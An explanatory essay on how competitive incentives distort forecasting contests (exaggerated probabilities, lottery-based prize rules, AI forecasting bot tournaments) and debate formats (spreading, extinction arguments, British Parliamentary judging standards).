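Eleven forecasters all believe that an event has probability 0.6. The forecaster with the lowest loss wins the only prize, with a random draw to break ties. If they all report 0.6, they tie whatever happens, and each has a 1 in 11 chance of the prize, or about 9%. If one forecaster reports 1.0 instead, that forecaster wins outright if the event happens, which has probability 0.6. Reporting 1.0 raises the forecaster's expected loss from 0.24 to 0.40, but the size of the loss doesn't matter because the prize depends only on rank.

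A report of 0.61 would win just as often while the other ten stay honest, with almost no loss of accuracy. But the others have the same reason to change their reports. If one of them reports 0.62, the forecaster at 0.61 can no longer win, because 0.62 is closer if the event happens and 0.60 is closer if it doesn't. Anyone betting on the event needs the highest report, so those forecasters keep outbidding one another until they reach 1.0. But if all eleven report 1.0, each again has a 9% chance, and anyone who drops to 0.99 will win alone the 40% of the time that the event doesn't happen. Those who bet against the event then undercut one another until they reach 0.

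*Equilibria in Large Position-Optimization Games* (Frongillo, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) gives a procedure for finding an equilibrium, where no forecaster can do better by changing only their own report. With these numbers, seven forecasters report 1 and four report 0. Those who report 1 each have an 8.6% chance of the prize, and those who report 0 each have a 10% chance. A forecaster who honestly reported 0.6 would never win. The average expected loss is about 0.47, nearly twice that of honest reporting. Someone who knew nothing about the event and reported 0.5 would have a loss of only 0.25.

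The average of the eleven reports is still 0.64, close to what all the forecasters believe, so an organiser who wants only the crowd's average has lost little. But an organiser who wants to use the winner's forecast, or hire the winner, has learned almost nothing. In *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021) even cite a result that, in a common model of forecasters' information, a simple average of strategic reports is more accurate than one of honest reports. They reply that the best methods of combining forecasts consistently beat simple averaging in practice, and can make use of honest reports.

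Exaggeration also strengthens the regressional effect because it makes entrants' scores depend more on luck. An exaggerated forecast has a worse expected score but a wider spread of possible scores, and only scores at the top of that spread can win.

The all-or-nothing outcome depends on having many forecasters, few questions and a belief that everyone shares. With ten independent questions, each with a shared belief of 0.6, Frongillo and colleagues can guarantee this equilibrium only if there are about 19,000 entrants. Forecasters can have reason to exaggerate without these conditions. Witkowski and colleagues describe two forecasters who put an event at 0.8 and 0.9. If both are honest, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she instead reports anything above 0.9, she believes her chance of winning rises to 80%.

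Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, studied forecasters who care about both their score and beating a rival. They found that such forecasters should typically exaggerate their probabilities towards 0 or 1. They also showed how someone who receives these forecasts can adjust them for the effect of competition, which requires a good idea of how much each forecaster cares about winning.

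### What entrants in real contests do

The clearest evidence comes from winners who have explained their methods. In 2017 the statistician Andrew Landgraf won a contest run by Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions, to predict the probability of each result in a US college basketball tournament. He beat more than 440 competitors, according to *The Statistician Way to Win Your College Hoops Bracket*, published by his employer, Battelle. In his account, quoted by Witkowski and colleagues, he built one model of the games and another of what his competitors were likely to submit, then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five, which carried prizes.

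A year earlier, a blogger had argued in *Scoring the Kaggle Contest* (2016) that anyone who wanted the money should gamble on at least some games, and called the contest "broken" for that reason. Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of another contest, in 2022, who tried to maximise the chance of winning rather than the chance that each answer was right. They estimated the chance of winning as the probability of being correct divided by the number of competitors with similar predictions. The same calculation gives the 8.6% chance of winning for each of the seven forecasters at 1.0.

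These accounts show that some capable entrants play for rank, but not how common this is or how much it changes the typical forecast. Contests select for people who play for rank well, and interviewers rarely talk to those who gambled and lost. Even if Landgraf's final probabilities were close to his beliefs, he put effort into modelling his rivals that could have gone into predicting basketball.

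*Time preference effects in forecasting* (Hoga and Lehmann, 2026) examines a different incentive, the timing of rewards, in questions about when something will happen, such as a volcanic eruption or a recession. If organisers score these forecasts only after the event, a forecaster who prefers rewards sooner has a reason to overstate the chance that it happens early, because an accurate forecast would then be rewarded sooner. Hoga and Lehmann found strong statistical evidence of this adjustment in tournament data. Forecasters who respond to a delay in rewards would plausibly respond to a winner-take-all prize too, but that is an inference.

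### Replacing the winner with a lottery

An organiser could remove the incentive to distort forecasts by paying every forecaster according to their Brier score instead of holding a contest. Organisers resist this because one large prize attracts more attention than many small payments and is easier to administer. So Witkowski and colleagues looked for a way to award a single prize without creating that incentive.

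They first proved that any such method must involve chance. For a single event with the rivals' reports fixed, a rule without chance gives each possible report one of four results: the forecaster always wins, never wins, wins only if the event happens, or wins only if it doesn't. There are infinitely many possible beliefs but only four results, so many reports must do equally well. Therefore, no rule without chance can make the honest report strictly better than every other report for every belief.

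Their solution is a lottery with unequal odds:

1. Turn each forecaster's Brier loss into points by subtracting it from 1.
2. Give each of the n forecasters a starting chance of 1/n.
3. Subtract the average of the other forecasters' points from the forecaster's own, divide the difference by n, and add the result to the starting chance.
4. Draw the winner using these chances, which always sum to 1.

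Suppose ten of the eleven forecasters report 0.6. If the eleventh does the same, all have equal points and a 9.1% chance of winning. If the eleventh reports 1.0, that forecaster's chance is 10.5% when the event happens and 3.3% when it doesn't, which averages 7.6%. A report of 0.61 also does slightly worse than an honest 0.6. The forecaster cannot affect the rivals' points, so only a better expected Brier score improves the odds, and honest reporting gives the best expected score. Kilgour and Gerchak (2004) introduced the idea of measuring each forecaster against the average of the others in *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules*, where they used it to set payments.

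Keeping forecasters honest in this way means that the best one usually loses. With n forecasters, nobody's chance of winning can exceed 2/n, so even a perfect forecaster facing ten who are always confidently wrong would win only 18% of the time. Organisers must also use a score that limits the possible loss, which rules out the logarithmic score that Kaggle used for its basketball contest. That score is also a proper rule, but it penalises a confident mistake without limit.

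### Asking more questions

Luck matters less in a contest with more questions. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) compares a forecaster who knows the true probabilities with one whose forecasts are 10% off. The weaker forecaster still has a 16% chance of finishing ahead after 100 questions, and a 2% chance after 400. Those figures are for a single rival, and in a large field many more forecasters could get lucky. Michael Lopez and Gregory Matthews won an earlier Kaggle basketball contest and its $15,000 prize, then ran simulations to see how lucky they had been. In some of them, the chance that theirs was the best entry was under 2%, as Science News reported in *NCAA tournament puts prediction strategies to the test*. Lopez adds in *On log-loss and scoring the NCAA tournament* that they won only because Kaggle disqualified someone who had submitted several entries.

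Asking more questions does not generally make honesty the best strategy in a contest that gives the prize to the highest score, although many organisers assume it does. Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024) prove this in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions*. In their example, one forecaster knows the true odds of every event, while the rest know nothing and start from 0.5. The well-informed forecaster does better by reporting a probability halfway between the truth and 0.5, however many questions there are.

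A smaller case shows why. Suppose the leader knows that each of 32 events has a 70% chance of going a particular way, and all the rivals report 0.5. If the leader reports 0.7, more than 60% of the events must go the expected way for the leader to win. If the leader reports 0.6, just over 55% is enough. Reporting 0.6 reduces the leader's chance of losing from 13% to 3%, but worsens the expected Brier score. Monroe and colleagues compare this to a sports team that slows the game down when it is ahead, while the team behind tries long shots. They also show that two forecasters will report nearly honestly if each has a real chance of winning and is unsure enough about what the other will report.

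Witkowski and colleagues combine the two repairs by holding a separate lottery for each question and giving the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. Honesty remains the best strategy, and the best forecaster's chance of winning approaches certainty as the number of questions grows. However, the method needs a great many independent questions. Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues (2021) show in *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* that the number of questions needed grows roughly in proportion to n log n, where n is the number of forecasters. If everyone were honest anyway, picking the highest score would need a number proportional to only log n.

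Suppose an organiser wants to be 95% sure of choosing, from 100 entrants, someone whose average squared error against the true probabilities is within 0.1 of the best. Their formulas guarantee this with about 1,500 questions for honest forecasters ranked by score, and about 440,000 for the lotteries. These are worst-case guarantees, so a real contest might need far fewer questions. Kaggle's 2017 contest, however, had only 2,278 possible pairings of teams. Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues propose a compromise that also picks the winner at random but favours the leaders much more strongly. It needs only about as many questions as ranking honest forecasters by score, but it keeps reports close to honest rather than exactly honest.

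### Keeping the prize for the highest score

*WOMAC* (Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that no meaningful competition has ever used either kind of lottery, partly because organisers dislike choosing winners at random. It proposes scoring each forecast against a combination of the other entrants' forecasts, weighted towards those who did best on the other questions, instead of against the outcome. Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.05 and happens anyway. A forecaster who said 0.06 gets a terrible Brier score despite being almost exactly right. If the other entrants' combined forecast is 0.04, the same forecaster scores well under the proposed method.

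The method removes much of the luck that makes gambling worthwhile. On real forecasting data, it predicted forecasters' later performance better than the usual ranking did. But Srinivasan and colleagues' proof that honesty can be an equilibrium covers only an ideal contest scored against the true probabilities, not the method itself. The method also introduces a new proxy, agreement with successful rivals, which could penalise a forecaster who knows something the rest have missed.

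### Tournaments with AI forecasters

Organisers now run similar contests for AI systems. For *Programming Prescience*, Dhawka, Wilson and Head (2026) interviewed 15 prize-winning builders of forecasting bots from a quarterly tournament. The top performers share a pool of $50,000, and the best can earn $5,000 or more. Sharing the pool makes an all-or-nothing gamble less attractive than it would be with one prize, though prizes still depend partly on rank. The bots also post their forecasts and reasoning where other entrants can read them, which would help anyone trying to model the competition as Landgraf did. The main difficulties the paper identifies, however, were getting bots to do factual research and reason coherently, and telling how well they were doing.

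A bot can also gain from gambling when nobody meant it to gamble. Paleka and colleagues imagine a test from September 2024 with many questions about American politics in 2025. Most of the answers depend partly on who wins the presidential election. A well-calibrated bot averages over both results, while an overconfident one bases all its answers on one party winning. If developers test many bots with different biases, one that happened to assume the right winner is likely to score highest. They may then adopt it as the best forecaster, much as laboratories copied careless methods in Smaldino and McElreath's simulation.

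Adding questions does little to fix this, because hundreds of questions that depend on one election test little more than a single guess. Paleka and colleagues are unsure whether the language models of 2025 gained from such bets, since the models' forecasts were not consistent enough across questions. They recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods, each with its own starting date, so that no single election or pandemic affects all the results. Live tournaments that do this would have to wait longer to name a winner.

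## American policy debate and very fast speech

Student debaters argue about policies that governments mostly never adopt, so no later event shows who was right, whereas forecasts can eventually be checked against what happened. A judge has to choose the winner from what the debaters said. The schools and colleges that pay for debate also want it to develop students' skills. *A Theory-Centered Model of Debate Assessment* (Corbit, 2017) lists critical thinking, research, communication and practice in applying these skills to real problems. The judge's decision is a proxy for these goals. In American policy debate, many students try to win that decision by talking two or three times as fast as other people.

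### A round of policy debate

Two teams of two students debate a resolution, a broad proposal for government action that stays the same all year. The affirmative team proposes a specific plan that fits the resolution. The negative team attacks the plan and defends either the present policy or an alternative. Every speech has a strict time limit. Each debater first speaks for eight minutes in high school or nine in college, and later gives a shorter rebuttal.

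Debaters spend much of their time reading aloud quotations from published sources, which they call evidence. In *For Argument's Sake*, an essay praising high school debate, Rothfeld remembers lugging plastic tubs of research on free-trade agreements and French social theory through school corridors at weekends.

While a debater speaks, the judge writes down each argument in shorthand on a sheet called the flow, and later adds the other side's answer. The debaters keep their own flows. At the end, the judge reviews the flow to see which arguments have not been refuted.

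### Unanswered arguments

If one side never answers an argument, debaters say that side has "dropped" it. By convention, the judge treats a dropped argument as conceded, and therefore as true, however weak it is. Justin Eckstein, a former director of debate at the University of Denver, gives the convention's formal name as the "burden of rejoinder" in Sounding Out!'s *Easy Listening* (2012).

The convention keeps the judge's own opinions out of the decision and makes the two teams respond to each other. At ordinary speaking speed, it is also a fair proxy for merit, because a team that has eight minutes to answer a dozen arguments and answers only eleven probably has no good reply to the twelfth.

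Suppose a debater needs 100 words to make an argument and 100 words to answer one. In eight minutes at 150 words per minute, a debater says 1,200 words and makes 12 arguments, and an opponent with the same time and speed can answer all of them. If the first debater speeds up to 300 words per minute, they can make 24 arguments, and an opponent still speaking at 150 can answer only 12. The other 12 count as true, although they are no better than before. The opponent can catch up by also speaking at 300, but then whoever reaches 350 first can make four arguments that the other has no time to answer.

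Debaters call this tactic spreading. Each increase in speed helps until the rival copies it, as showmanship did for the two debaters choosing between substance and show. In *Speed in L/D*, McCrady, a high school coach, writes that fast speech also makes it hard for opponents to take usable notes and can demoralise them before they reply. McCrady worried that speed would spread "out of necessity", because a debater who wants to win has to talk faster to cover a fast opponent's points.

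The unanswered-argument rule can reward bad arguments even if nobody speeds up. Suppose a strong argument takes 200 words and has a 50% chance of surviving an answer, while a weak one takes 50 words and has a 5% chance. In 1,200 words, a debater can make six strong arguments. The opponent answers all six, and three survive on average. If the debater makes 24 weak arguments instead, the opponent has time to answer only half of them, so 12 survive by default and an average of 0.6 of the others survive an answer. In a real debate, one surviving argument can outweigh ten others, and a skilled opponent can dispose of several bad arguments with one reply. But debaters still have a reason to prefer arguments that are quick to make and slow to answer.

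Spreading, the practice of speaking very fast, weakens the case for competition as a cure for Goodhart's law, because that case relies on rivals exposing each other's tricks. Policy debaters can often detect a bad argument and gain by exposing it, but spreading leaves them too little time to do so.

Spreading is an example of the adversarial variant of Goodhart's law, and more exactly of the cobra effect, in which an agent finds another cause of the metric that had hardly varied before. Here the metric is the number of unanswered arguments, and the other cause is the rate of speech. The mechanism is causal, because speaking faster leaves more arguments unanswered without improving any of them. It is also partly extremal, because an unanswered argument at 150 words per minute suggests that a team had no answer, but at 350 it may only mean that the team ran out of time.

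A team can make many arguments and still lose. The National Debate Tournament's *NDT Alumni News for 2021* (2021) describes that year's college final, in which Dartmouth proposed a narrower reading of "armed attack" in the NATO treaty. Michigan replied with nine lines of argument in addition to any direct attack on Dartmouth's case. Two were objections that the plan was off the topic, five were alternative plans, and two were warnings of harmful side effects. Dartmouth answered them all and won by five judges to none. Making more arguments may therefore give no advantage between evenly matched teams, and it matters most when one side can't answer them all.

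### How fast debaters speak

Adults normally speak at 120 to 150 words per minute, according to Macmillan's *Adjust Your Speaking Rate*. Southworth reports in *The 1990s and the Evolution of Debate* that finalists at the National Debate Tournament, the main college championship, spoke at more than 200 words per minute in 1949 and had reached 318 by 1990. Eckstein wrote in 2012 that highly successful debaters sometimes reach 400, and Corbit mentions 450. The last two figures describe exceptional speeds, so they don't show that the typical finalist kept getting faster after 1990.

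Eckstein puts the threshold for passive comprehension at about 210 words per minute. *A Correlational Study of Listening Rate* describes a 1966 experiment in which 100 college students adjusted a recording to the speed they preferred, which averaged 207 words per minute. People can understand speech faster than they prefer to hear it, so neither figure is a sharp limit. Still, both suggest that an untrained listener would have struggled to follow the 1990 finalists, who spoke about 50% faster.

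The amount of evidence also rose. Southworth, who debated in the 1960s and later judged, counted 62 quotations in the 1969 final and 192 in the 1984 final. Two short speeches in the 1984 round contained 26 quotations, more than all the debaters read in the entire 1949 or 1952 final. In 1948, by contrast, when a magazine asked three leading college coaches to name debaters' worst faults, all three put some form of poor preparation or thin evidence first.

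When Southworth was a debater, judges never read the quotations for themselves after a round, but by 1975 virtually all of them did. In Southworth's view, this taught debaters that evidence mattered more, and teams began to prefer judges who read it. The practice also removed a limit on speed, since debaters no longer had to speak every quotation clearly enough for judges to understand it.

*Understanding the Spread*, by ratblurt959, quotes drills from an Atlanta debate organisation that tell students to "practice reading words without understanding what those words are saying", because thinking about the meaning slows their speech. The list also includes clarity drills, such as exaggerating every syllable, so that the judge can still make out the words.

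### Do faster debaters win more?

In a 1979 study, Janet Vasilius and Dan DeStephen's data did not support their prediction that faster debaters would do better at tournaments, as would be expected if more arguments per minute meant more wins. Nor did the data support their predictions that large amounts of evidence and heavy use of jargon would each go with success, or that all three traits would tend to occur together. Shelton (1983), in *Variables That Affect Success in Debate*, quotes their view that many things contribute to success and that delivery, at least when measured in numbers, "may be of little importance".

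This is evidence against a crude version of the theory, in which judges reward whoever says the most words, but it is much weaker evidence against the idea that competition forces debaters to speak fast. If everyone at a tournament speaks at 290 to 310 words per minute, the fastest debater gains only 160 words on the slowest in an eight-minute speech, or fewer than two of the 100-word arguments in the example above. Skill and luck would easily hide an advantage that small. A debater who spoke at 150 words per minute would be 12 arguments behind, but the data would include no such debater if slow speakers had already adapted or quit. Competition can therefore make everyone speak fast and still produce the null result that Vasilius and DeStephen found.

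The null result would be the same if speed made no difference. To tell the two explanations apart, a researcher would need to have comparable teams argue the same case at different speeds before the same kind of judge.

The lack of a link between speed and evidence is harder to explain away. If the fast debaters of 1979 were not the ones with the most evidence, some of them must have been using their speed for something else, perhaps their own analysis or more arguments. This complicates the usual account that debaters speak faster so that they can read more evidence, although speed and evidence did rise together in the national finals over the decades. An earlier study by James Benson, which Shelton cites, did find a link between evidence and success. Debaters who reached the elimination rounds of major tournaments used about 25% more evidence than other experienced debaters and nearly 60%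 more than novices. Benson's comparison can't show that evidence wins rounds either, because the best debaters may both research more and argue better.

Shelton also collected judges' marks from 42 debates at a tournament at Northwestern University. Marks for analysis, reasoning, evidence, organisation, refutation and delivery together identified the winner more than 60% of the time, but winners and losers did not differ significantly on delivery. However, delivery marks rate how well a debater spoke, not how fast. A judge could mark a debater down for gabbling and still vote for them because the other side had left an argument unanswered.

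### Everything leads to nuclear war

Debaters also look for arguments whose consequences are so large that they outweigh everything else. *Why Do Debaters Speak So Fast* (2020), a post on the debate website The 3NR, recommends a description in *The Topeka School*, a novel by the former champion debater Ben Lerner. One character opposes a plan to enforce child support payments, arguing that it will overburden the courts, that this will cause civil collapse, and that China or North Korea will launch a nuclear strike in the resulting power vacuum. The narrator remarks that almost every plan, however minor, would lead to nuclear holocaust.

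Eckstein describes the 2012 college final, in which the negative team argued that its alternatives would save President Obama's political capital for the Jackson-Vanik trade legislation. If the affirmative team had not answered this argument, the judges would have had to accept that its plan for the Middle East would lead to nuclear war between the United States and Russia, and to human extinction.

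Judges are supposed to weigh the size of a harm by its probability, which works well when both are in a familiar range. Suppose a chain like Lerner's has four uncertain links and ends in a war that kills a billion people. If each link has a one-in-ten chance, the chain has a one-in-10,000 chance, and the expected loss is 100,000 lives. If each link has a one-in-a-thousand chance, the expected loss is a thousandth of one life. Nobody can tell which guess is closer, yet the choice changes the expected loss by a factor of 100 million. If the other team drops the argument, the judge doesn't discount it for probability.

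Extinction arguments are an example of the extremal variant of Goodhart's law. A method of comparison that suits ordinary harms breaks down for the most extreme ones, and competition pushes debaters towards those. A critique of high school debate in the magazine *America* likens a successful extinction argument to a completed "Hail Mary pass", the long, desperate throw at the end of an American football game.

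A long chain of argument fails if one link breaks. In Eckstein's example, the affirmative team could reply that Obama had no political capital to save. If the negative team missed that short reply, its whole argument would collapse. So the unanswered-argument rule can also work against a far-fetched scenario, provided the other team has time to find the weakest link. Eckstein still thinks the pressure favors far-fetched scenarios overall. He describes a "race to the margins", in which teams look for obscure arguments to beat more probable ones. They value expert evidence for its usefulness in the round and have little time to ask whether it is credible.

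### Arguments about debating

A team can also leave the topic and argue about the debate itself. In the mildest form, it claims that the other side's plan falls outside the resolution. It can also claim that the other side has debated unfairly and should lose for it. In the 2021 final, Michigan reserved the right to abandon any of its five alternative plans later in the round. Dartmouth could have asked the judges to vote against Michigan for that alone, but won without raising it. A third form is the kritik, a philosophical objection to the assumptions behind an opponent's case.

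As a way of winning, this is closest to direct manipulation, a form of the causal variant. The debater tries to change how the judge decides without changing the case for or against the policy. It differs from a teacher secretly changing marks because the complaint may be justified. If judges refused to hear complaints that a plan was off topic, teams could debate whatever they liked. A Goodhart effect occurs when a team raises the complaint mainly because its opponents are unlikely to have prepared an answer or to have time to give one.

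People often disagree about whether an argument is a tactic or a sincere criticism. Corbit regards both spreading and the kritik as ploys rather than sound argument. The National Debate Tournament's *NDT Book 2020* (2020) describes arguments of this kind moving beyond rounds into serious disagreement over how and where to hold tournaments and how to assign judges.

### The case for speed

Defenders of fast debate say that it allows more research and deeper argument than a style designed to please an untrained audience. A debater speaking at 300 words per minute can read twice as much evidence as one at 150, and can fully explain an objection that a slower speaker would have to leave out. Even Eckstein, who criticizes speed's effect on listening, compares the research that teams collect in a year to a master's thesis.

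Debaters can use the extra words to develop two arguments thoroughly or to add ten more, and the rule on unanswered arguments favours adding more. But a team can start with many arguments and later concentrate on the one its opponents handled worst, so a broad opening speech doesn't rule out a detailed ending.

The defenders have a stronger case when they say that trained judges can follow very fast speech. McCrady, who dislikes fast debate, accepts that some judges can and respects their skill. McCrady also describes judges who cannot follow but refuse to penalise the speaker, and even give credit for putting the opponent at a disadvantage. These judges reward the proxy after losing track of the goal. Nobody can tell from the result alone which kind of judge decided a round.

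Part of the dispute is about what debate is for. After serving on a jury, McCrady wanted students to speak like the prosecutor, whose slow and well-organised case every juror could follow. But in a survey from the 1970s that Shelton cites, members of the American Forensic Association, which represents debate educators, ranked speaking ability last among their educational objectives. If they were right, a round may still serve its purpose when the public can't understand it. Fast speech is harder to excuse if the students themselves don't understand what they are reading, because almost everyone considers critical thinking a goal of debate.

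Corbit cites research suggesting that debaters can develop better communication and critical thinking skills than their peers. That supports debate in general, but it doesn't show whether fast debate teaches more or less than slow debate.

### Searching for a slower format

Complaints about speed are much older than the tactic's modern form. The 3NR (2020) found many of today's complaints in a 1918 article by Charles Lindsley, a professor at the University of Minnesota. Since then, reformers have repeatedly started new kinds of debate to get away from fast speech.

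According to Corbit, college debate judges in the 1970s at first objected in their written decisions to speed and jargon, then came to accept both and taught their own students to use them. Groups that left in protest to form new leagues, including the Cross Examination Debate Association, soon adopted the tactics they had condemned. In 1994 about thirty educators left that association and founded the National Educational Debate Association, which draws half of its judges from outside debate coaching.

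High schools tried new events, including Lincoln-Douglas debate, which became a national event in 1979. It sets one student against another, usually on a question of values, and its founders wanted debaters to speak more naturally. McCrady later watched a debater win a Lincoln-Douglas round at more than 200 words per minute against an opponent speaking little more than half as fast. By 2020, according to The 3NR, the event was often as fast as policy debate.

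Public Forum followed in 2002. Early on it was called Ted Turner debate, after the founder of the news channel CNN, who hoped that any reasonably informed member of the public could walk in and pick the winner. The opening speeches last only four minutes, and the topic changes every month or two, which limits how much evidence a team can accumulate. Soon after winning a national high school championship, McCordick wrote in *300 Words a Minute, and Going Nowhere* that debaters sometimes exceed 300 words per minute. The 3NR reported in 2020 that many Public Forum rounds had become as fast as policy debate.

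None of these changes removed the advantage of leaving an opponent with too much to answer, and a short time limit may even have made the problem worse by making every second more valuable. Former debaters often return as judges and coaches, and they are likely to reward the style they learned. Competition probably explains much of the return of speed, but The 3NR suggests that many teenagers also simply find it thrilling, in the way that others enjoy hardcore punk.

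Later reforms deal with speed directly. Big Questions, a high school format introduced in 2016, requires a conversational speed and tone. The rules for college Lincoln-Douglas debate published by the University of Lynchburg encourage judges to warn anyone who speaks too fast. A debater who ignores the warning should be given a loss, even if they would otherwise have won. If both debaters ignore it, both can lose. The rules also tell people to report any judge who encourages fast speech.

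Such a rule changes the incentive only if judges enforce it. Suppose a fast debater always beats a slow one unless the judge penalises speed. Against a slow rival, speaking slowly is the better choice only if judges impose the penalty more than half the time. Against a fast rival, more than a third of the time is enough, because two fast debaters can both lose. The warning weakens the rule somewhat, since a debater can start fast and slow down only when told to.

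### Lay judges

The simplest defence is a judge from outside debate, such as a parent or a teacher of another subject. Lay judges don't give credit for arguments they can't follow, so debaters gain nothing by speaking too fast for them. This works in individual rounds. Lerner's narrator mentions highly ranked teams that misread their judges, spoke too fast, and went out early.

Using lay judges also replaces one proxy with another. A lay judge may be swayed by confidence or a pleasant voice, and may know too little about the subject to catch a false statement that an expert would reject. Teams that sometimes face lay judges don't have to give up spreading either, because they can learn two styles and use whichever suits the judge.

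Teams also have some influence over who judges them. At many tournaments they rank the available judges in advance, and the organisers try to assign one whom both sides rate highly, a system called mutual preference judging. Fast teams are likely to give low rankings to judges who penalise speed, so those judges are likely to hear fewer fast teams. The *NDT Book 2020* records "significant pushback" against the system from people who think it shuts out other perspectives and protects policy teams from having to consider the wider implications of their arguments.

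Fast debate was still well established in 2025 and 2026. The National Debate Tournament's *NDT Alumni News for 2025* (2025) reports that the college championship met for the 79th time that year. In Public Forum, speed remains less common among beginners but is increasing at the top level. This account is based on observers' impressions rather than measured speaking rates, so the size of the recent increase is unclear.

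Preparation has grown too. *100,000+ Students Are About to Spend the Year Arguing About AI* (Bauschard, 2026) reports that the Public Forum topic for September and October 2026 was a moratorium on building very large data centres. According to *What High School Debaters Have Really Been Learning About AI* (Downes, 2026), by late October Bauschard had covered the arguments from some 10,000 debates on the topic in a scouting file of more than 2,100 pages. A file like that can make surprise less useful by helping a team write answers to unusual arguments in advance, though the team still has only four minutes to read them out.

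## British Parliamentary debate and the dispute over truth-seeking

University debating societies around the world use the British Parliamentary format. Students learn the motion only 15 minutes before the first speech, so a 2,100-page file on one topic would be of little use. Defenders of the format think its rules for judges prevent the worst tactics of policy debate, while critics think it has the same problem and only makes it harder to see.

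### How a round works

Four teams of two students take part. The opening and closing government teams argue for the motion, and the opening and closing opposition teams argue against it. Organisers assign the sides at random. Each student gives one seven-minute speech. WUDC's *Debating and Judging Manual* (2023), the rulebook of the World Universities Debating Championships, lets partners confer only with each other while they prepare, and lets them use electronic devices only as stopwatches or offline dictionaries. The version cited here is the original text, which senior judges compiled for the 2015 championship and which was still circulating in 2023. WUDC overhauled the manual in 2021 and amended it for the 2026 championship, so some details may have changed.

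Judges rank the four teams, giving three points for first place and none for last, so each team also competes with the other team on its own side. A closing team has to add new arguments without contradicting the opening team. If the opening government makes a mistake, the closing government will lose credit for pointing it out, even if it sees exactly what is wrong, so only the two opposition teams are free to expose the mistake.

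The rules give those two rivals some help. During the middle five minutes of a speech, opponents can offer a "point of information", an interjection of up to 15 seconds, and the speaker should accept at least one. The last speaker on each side may not add new arguments, so a team can't save its best point until nobody has time to answer it.

### The ordinary intelligent voter

At WUDC, the team most persuasive to an "ordinary intelligent voter" wins. Judges imagine themselves as this voter, who follows the news closely, has no specialist knowledge and no opinion on the motion, and sees through deception and logical fallacies. WUDC admits that the voter is "quite unlike most, or perhaps any, real world people". The standard therefore differs from using lay judges, because a judge cannot justify rewarding rabble-rousing by saying that a typical voter would have fallen for it. The World Schools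 Debating Championships (WSDC) uses the same standard.

Defenders of British Parliamentary debate think it is hard to game because it doesn't reward known tricks. Neither the number of arguments nor their cleverness counts in itself. A judge who can't follow a very fast speaker can't find the speech persuasive. Complaints about how the other team is debating rarely help a voter decide whether a policy is good.

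The effect on weak arguments could be large. In the earlier policy debate example, 24 weak arguments did better than six strong ones because half of the weak ones went unanswered. If the judge instead discounted every weak argument as heavily as a good answer would have, each would have a 5% chance of surviving. On average, 1.2 of the 24 would survive, compared with three of the six strong ones. But judges would have to be consistent. If they gave full credit to even one in six of the unanswered arguments, the 24 weak arguments would do about as well as the six strong ones.

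Consistency is difficult because WUDC also wants judges to keep their own knowledge out of the decision. A judge may use the fact that Russia is a major oil producer, which any newspaper reader would know, but not the details of Iraqi troop movements. A judge who knows that a claim about those movements is false should therefore accept it, unless another debater challenges it or it is wildly implausible. This makes the result depend less on who is judging, but it also stops judges from rejecting some claims they know are false. The other debaters may not catch these claims either, because they have had no chance to research the subject.

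Judges also have to separate style from substance. At WUDC, style alone cannot win an argument, but judges can credit language that conveys why something matters. "Life-threatening poverty" does this better than "subsistence level deprivation". A judge who is enjoying a speech may find it hard to tell a vivid explanation from a line written for applause.

One debater and judge with about eight years' experience thinks an eloquent judge could plausibly justify a wide range of results in a close round. Such a loose standard gives debaters no fixed formula to exploit, but it also makes it hard to tell whether a judge has applied it. The same debater recalls two fashions that should not have worked. Between 2019 and 2023, speakers liked to call their reasons "structural" even when they had identified no structural cause. In 2021 and 2022, many delivered so many arguments so quickly that they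 were hard to follow, perhaps because people had begun taking notes on laptops during the pandemic. If these recollections are right, changes in judging habits can bring back fast speaking even when the written standard stays the same.

### The exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum

Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. In 2021 the organisers of a debating championship on its ideas wrote about the event on the movement's forum. They wanted to introduce debaters to effective altruism, not to promote debating to effective altruists, but commenters argued about whether competitive debate has anything to do with finding the truth.

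Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion site LessWrong, argued that every variant of debate was badly Goodharted, so that winning no longer reflected good reasoning. He saw fast talking as a symptom, because if debate had failed to prevent something so obvious, it probably had no defence against subtler tactics either. The speed itself did not worry him much, since he could imagine a court that worked well with everyone talking at double speed.

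Habryka had seen some of those tactics in his own high school debates, where nobody spoke fast. Teams relied on terrible studies that opponents could not practically challenge, or kept an argument obscure until the last minute. He also described a friend who had won high-level policy rounds by telling stories about pirates for most of the available time, then arguing that debate was so broken that everyone was better off learning about pirates.

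An experienced British Parliamentary judge replied that most of this came from other formats. The judge argued that the ordinary intelligent voter standard was practically designed to be hard to Goodhart, and that a judge who applied it would not have rewarded such tactics. In a quick look through recent world championship finals, the judge found only one in which the speakers came close to debating about debate, and its motion was that university debating had done more harm than good. Ordinary rounds may be worse, because finals have the best judges. But finals also have the most skilled and motivated competitors, and some of them would probably have attacked the institution of debate if that were a winning tactic in this format.

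A debater from an American league that uses judges from the local community also reported a different experience with bad studies. They had often challenged the methods of opponents' sources and had to defend those of their own.

Habryka accepted that he knew British Parliamentary debate less well and softened one of his claims. He then watched several debates in that format, including the most popular world championship video on YouTube, and became more worried. He thought the opening speaker relied on poor rhetorical arguments and used the audience's laughter to dismiss the other side. He said the speed of policy debate at least makes it obvious that everyone is playing a game, whereas these speakers might come to believe what they were saying.

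Another viewer of the same video found it less bad than expected but learned nothing from it. This viewer noticed that the audience applauded a speaker who credited redistribution with lifting China out of poverty, when industrial growth was a much more likely cause. A handful of debates is a small sample, and the most-watched one may be unusually theatrical.

The British Parliamentary judge granted that the format has three faults. Debaters get only fifteen minutes to prepare, which makes the game better but leaves their arguments with very little evidence. Judges sometimes reward applause lines, although they are not supposed to. And debaters rarely gain by admitting that they are losing a point, so they say "even if that's true" and move on to another. In this judge's experience, debaters are good at dropping these habits outside the debating room.

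The third fault is the most serious for anyone who wants debate to find the truth, because even a perfect judge would not remove it. Suppose a team realises halfway through a round that one of its three arguments is wrong. If it says so, the judge will ignore that argument, whereas the judge might accept the argument if the team keeps defending it. Unless judges give credit for candour, the team will usually do better by defending an argument it no longer believes.

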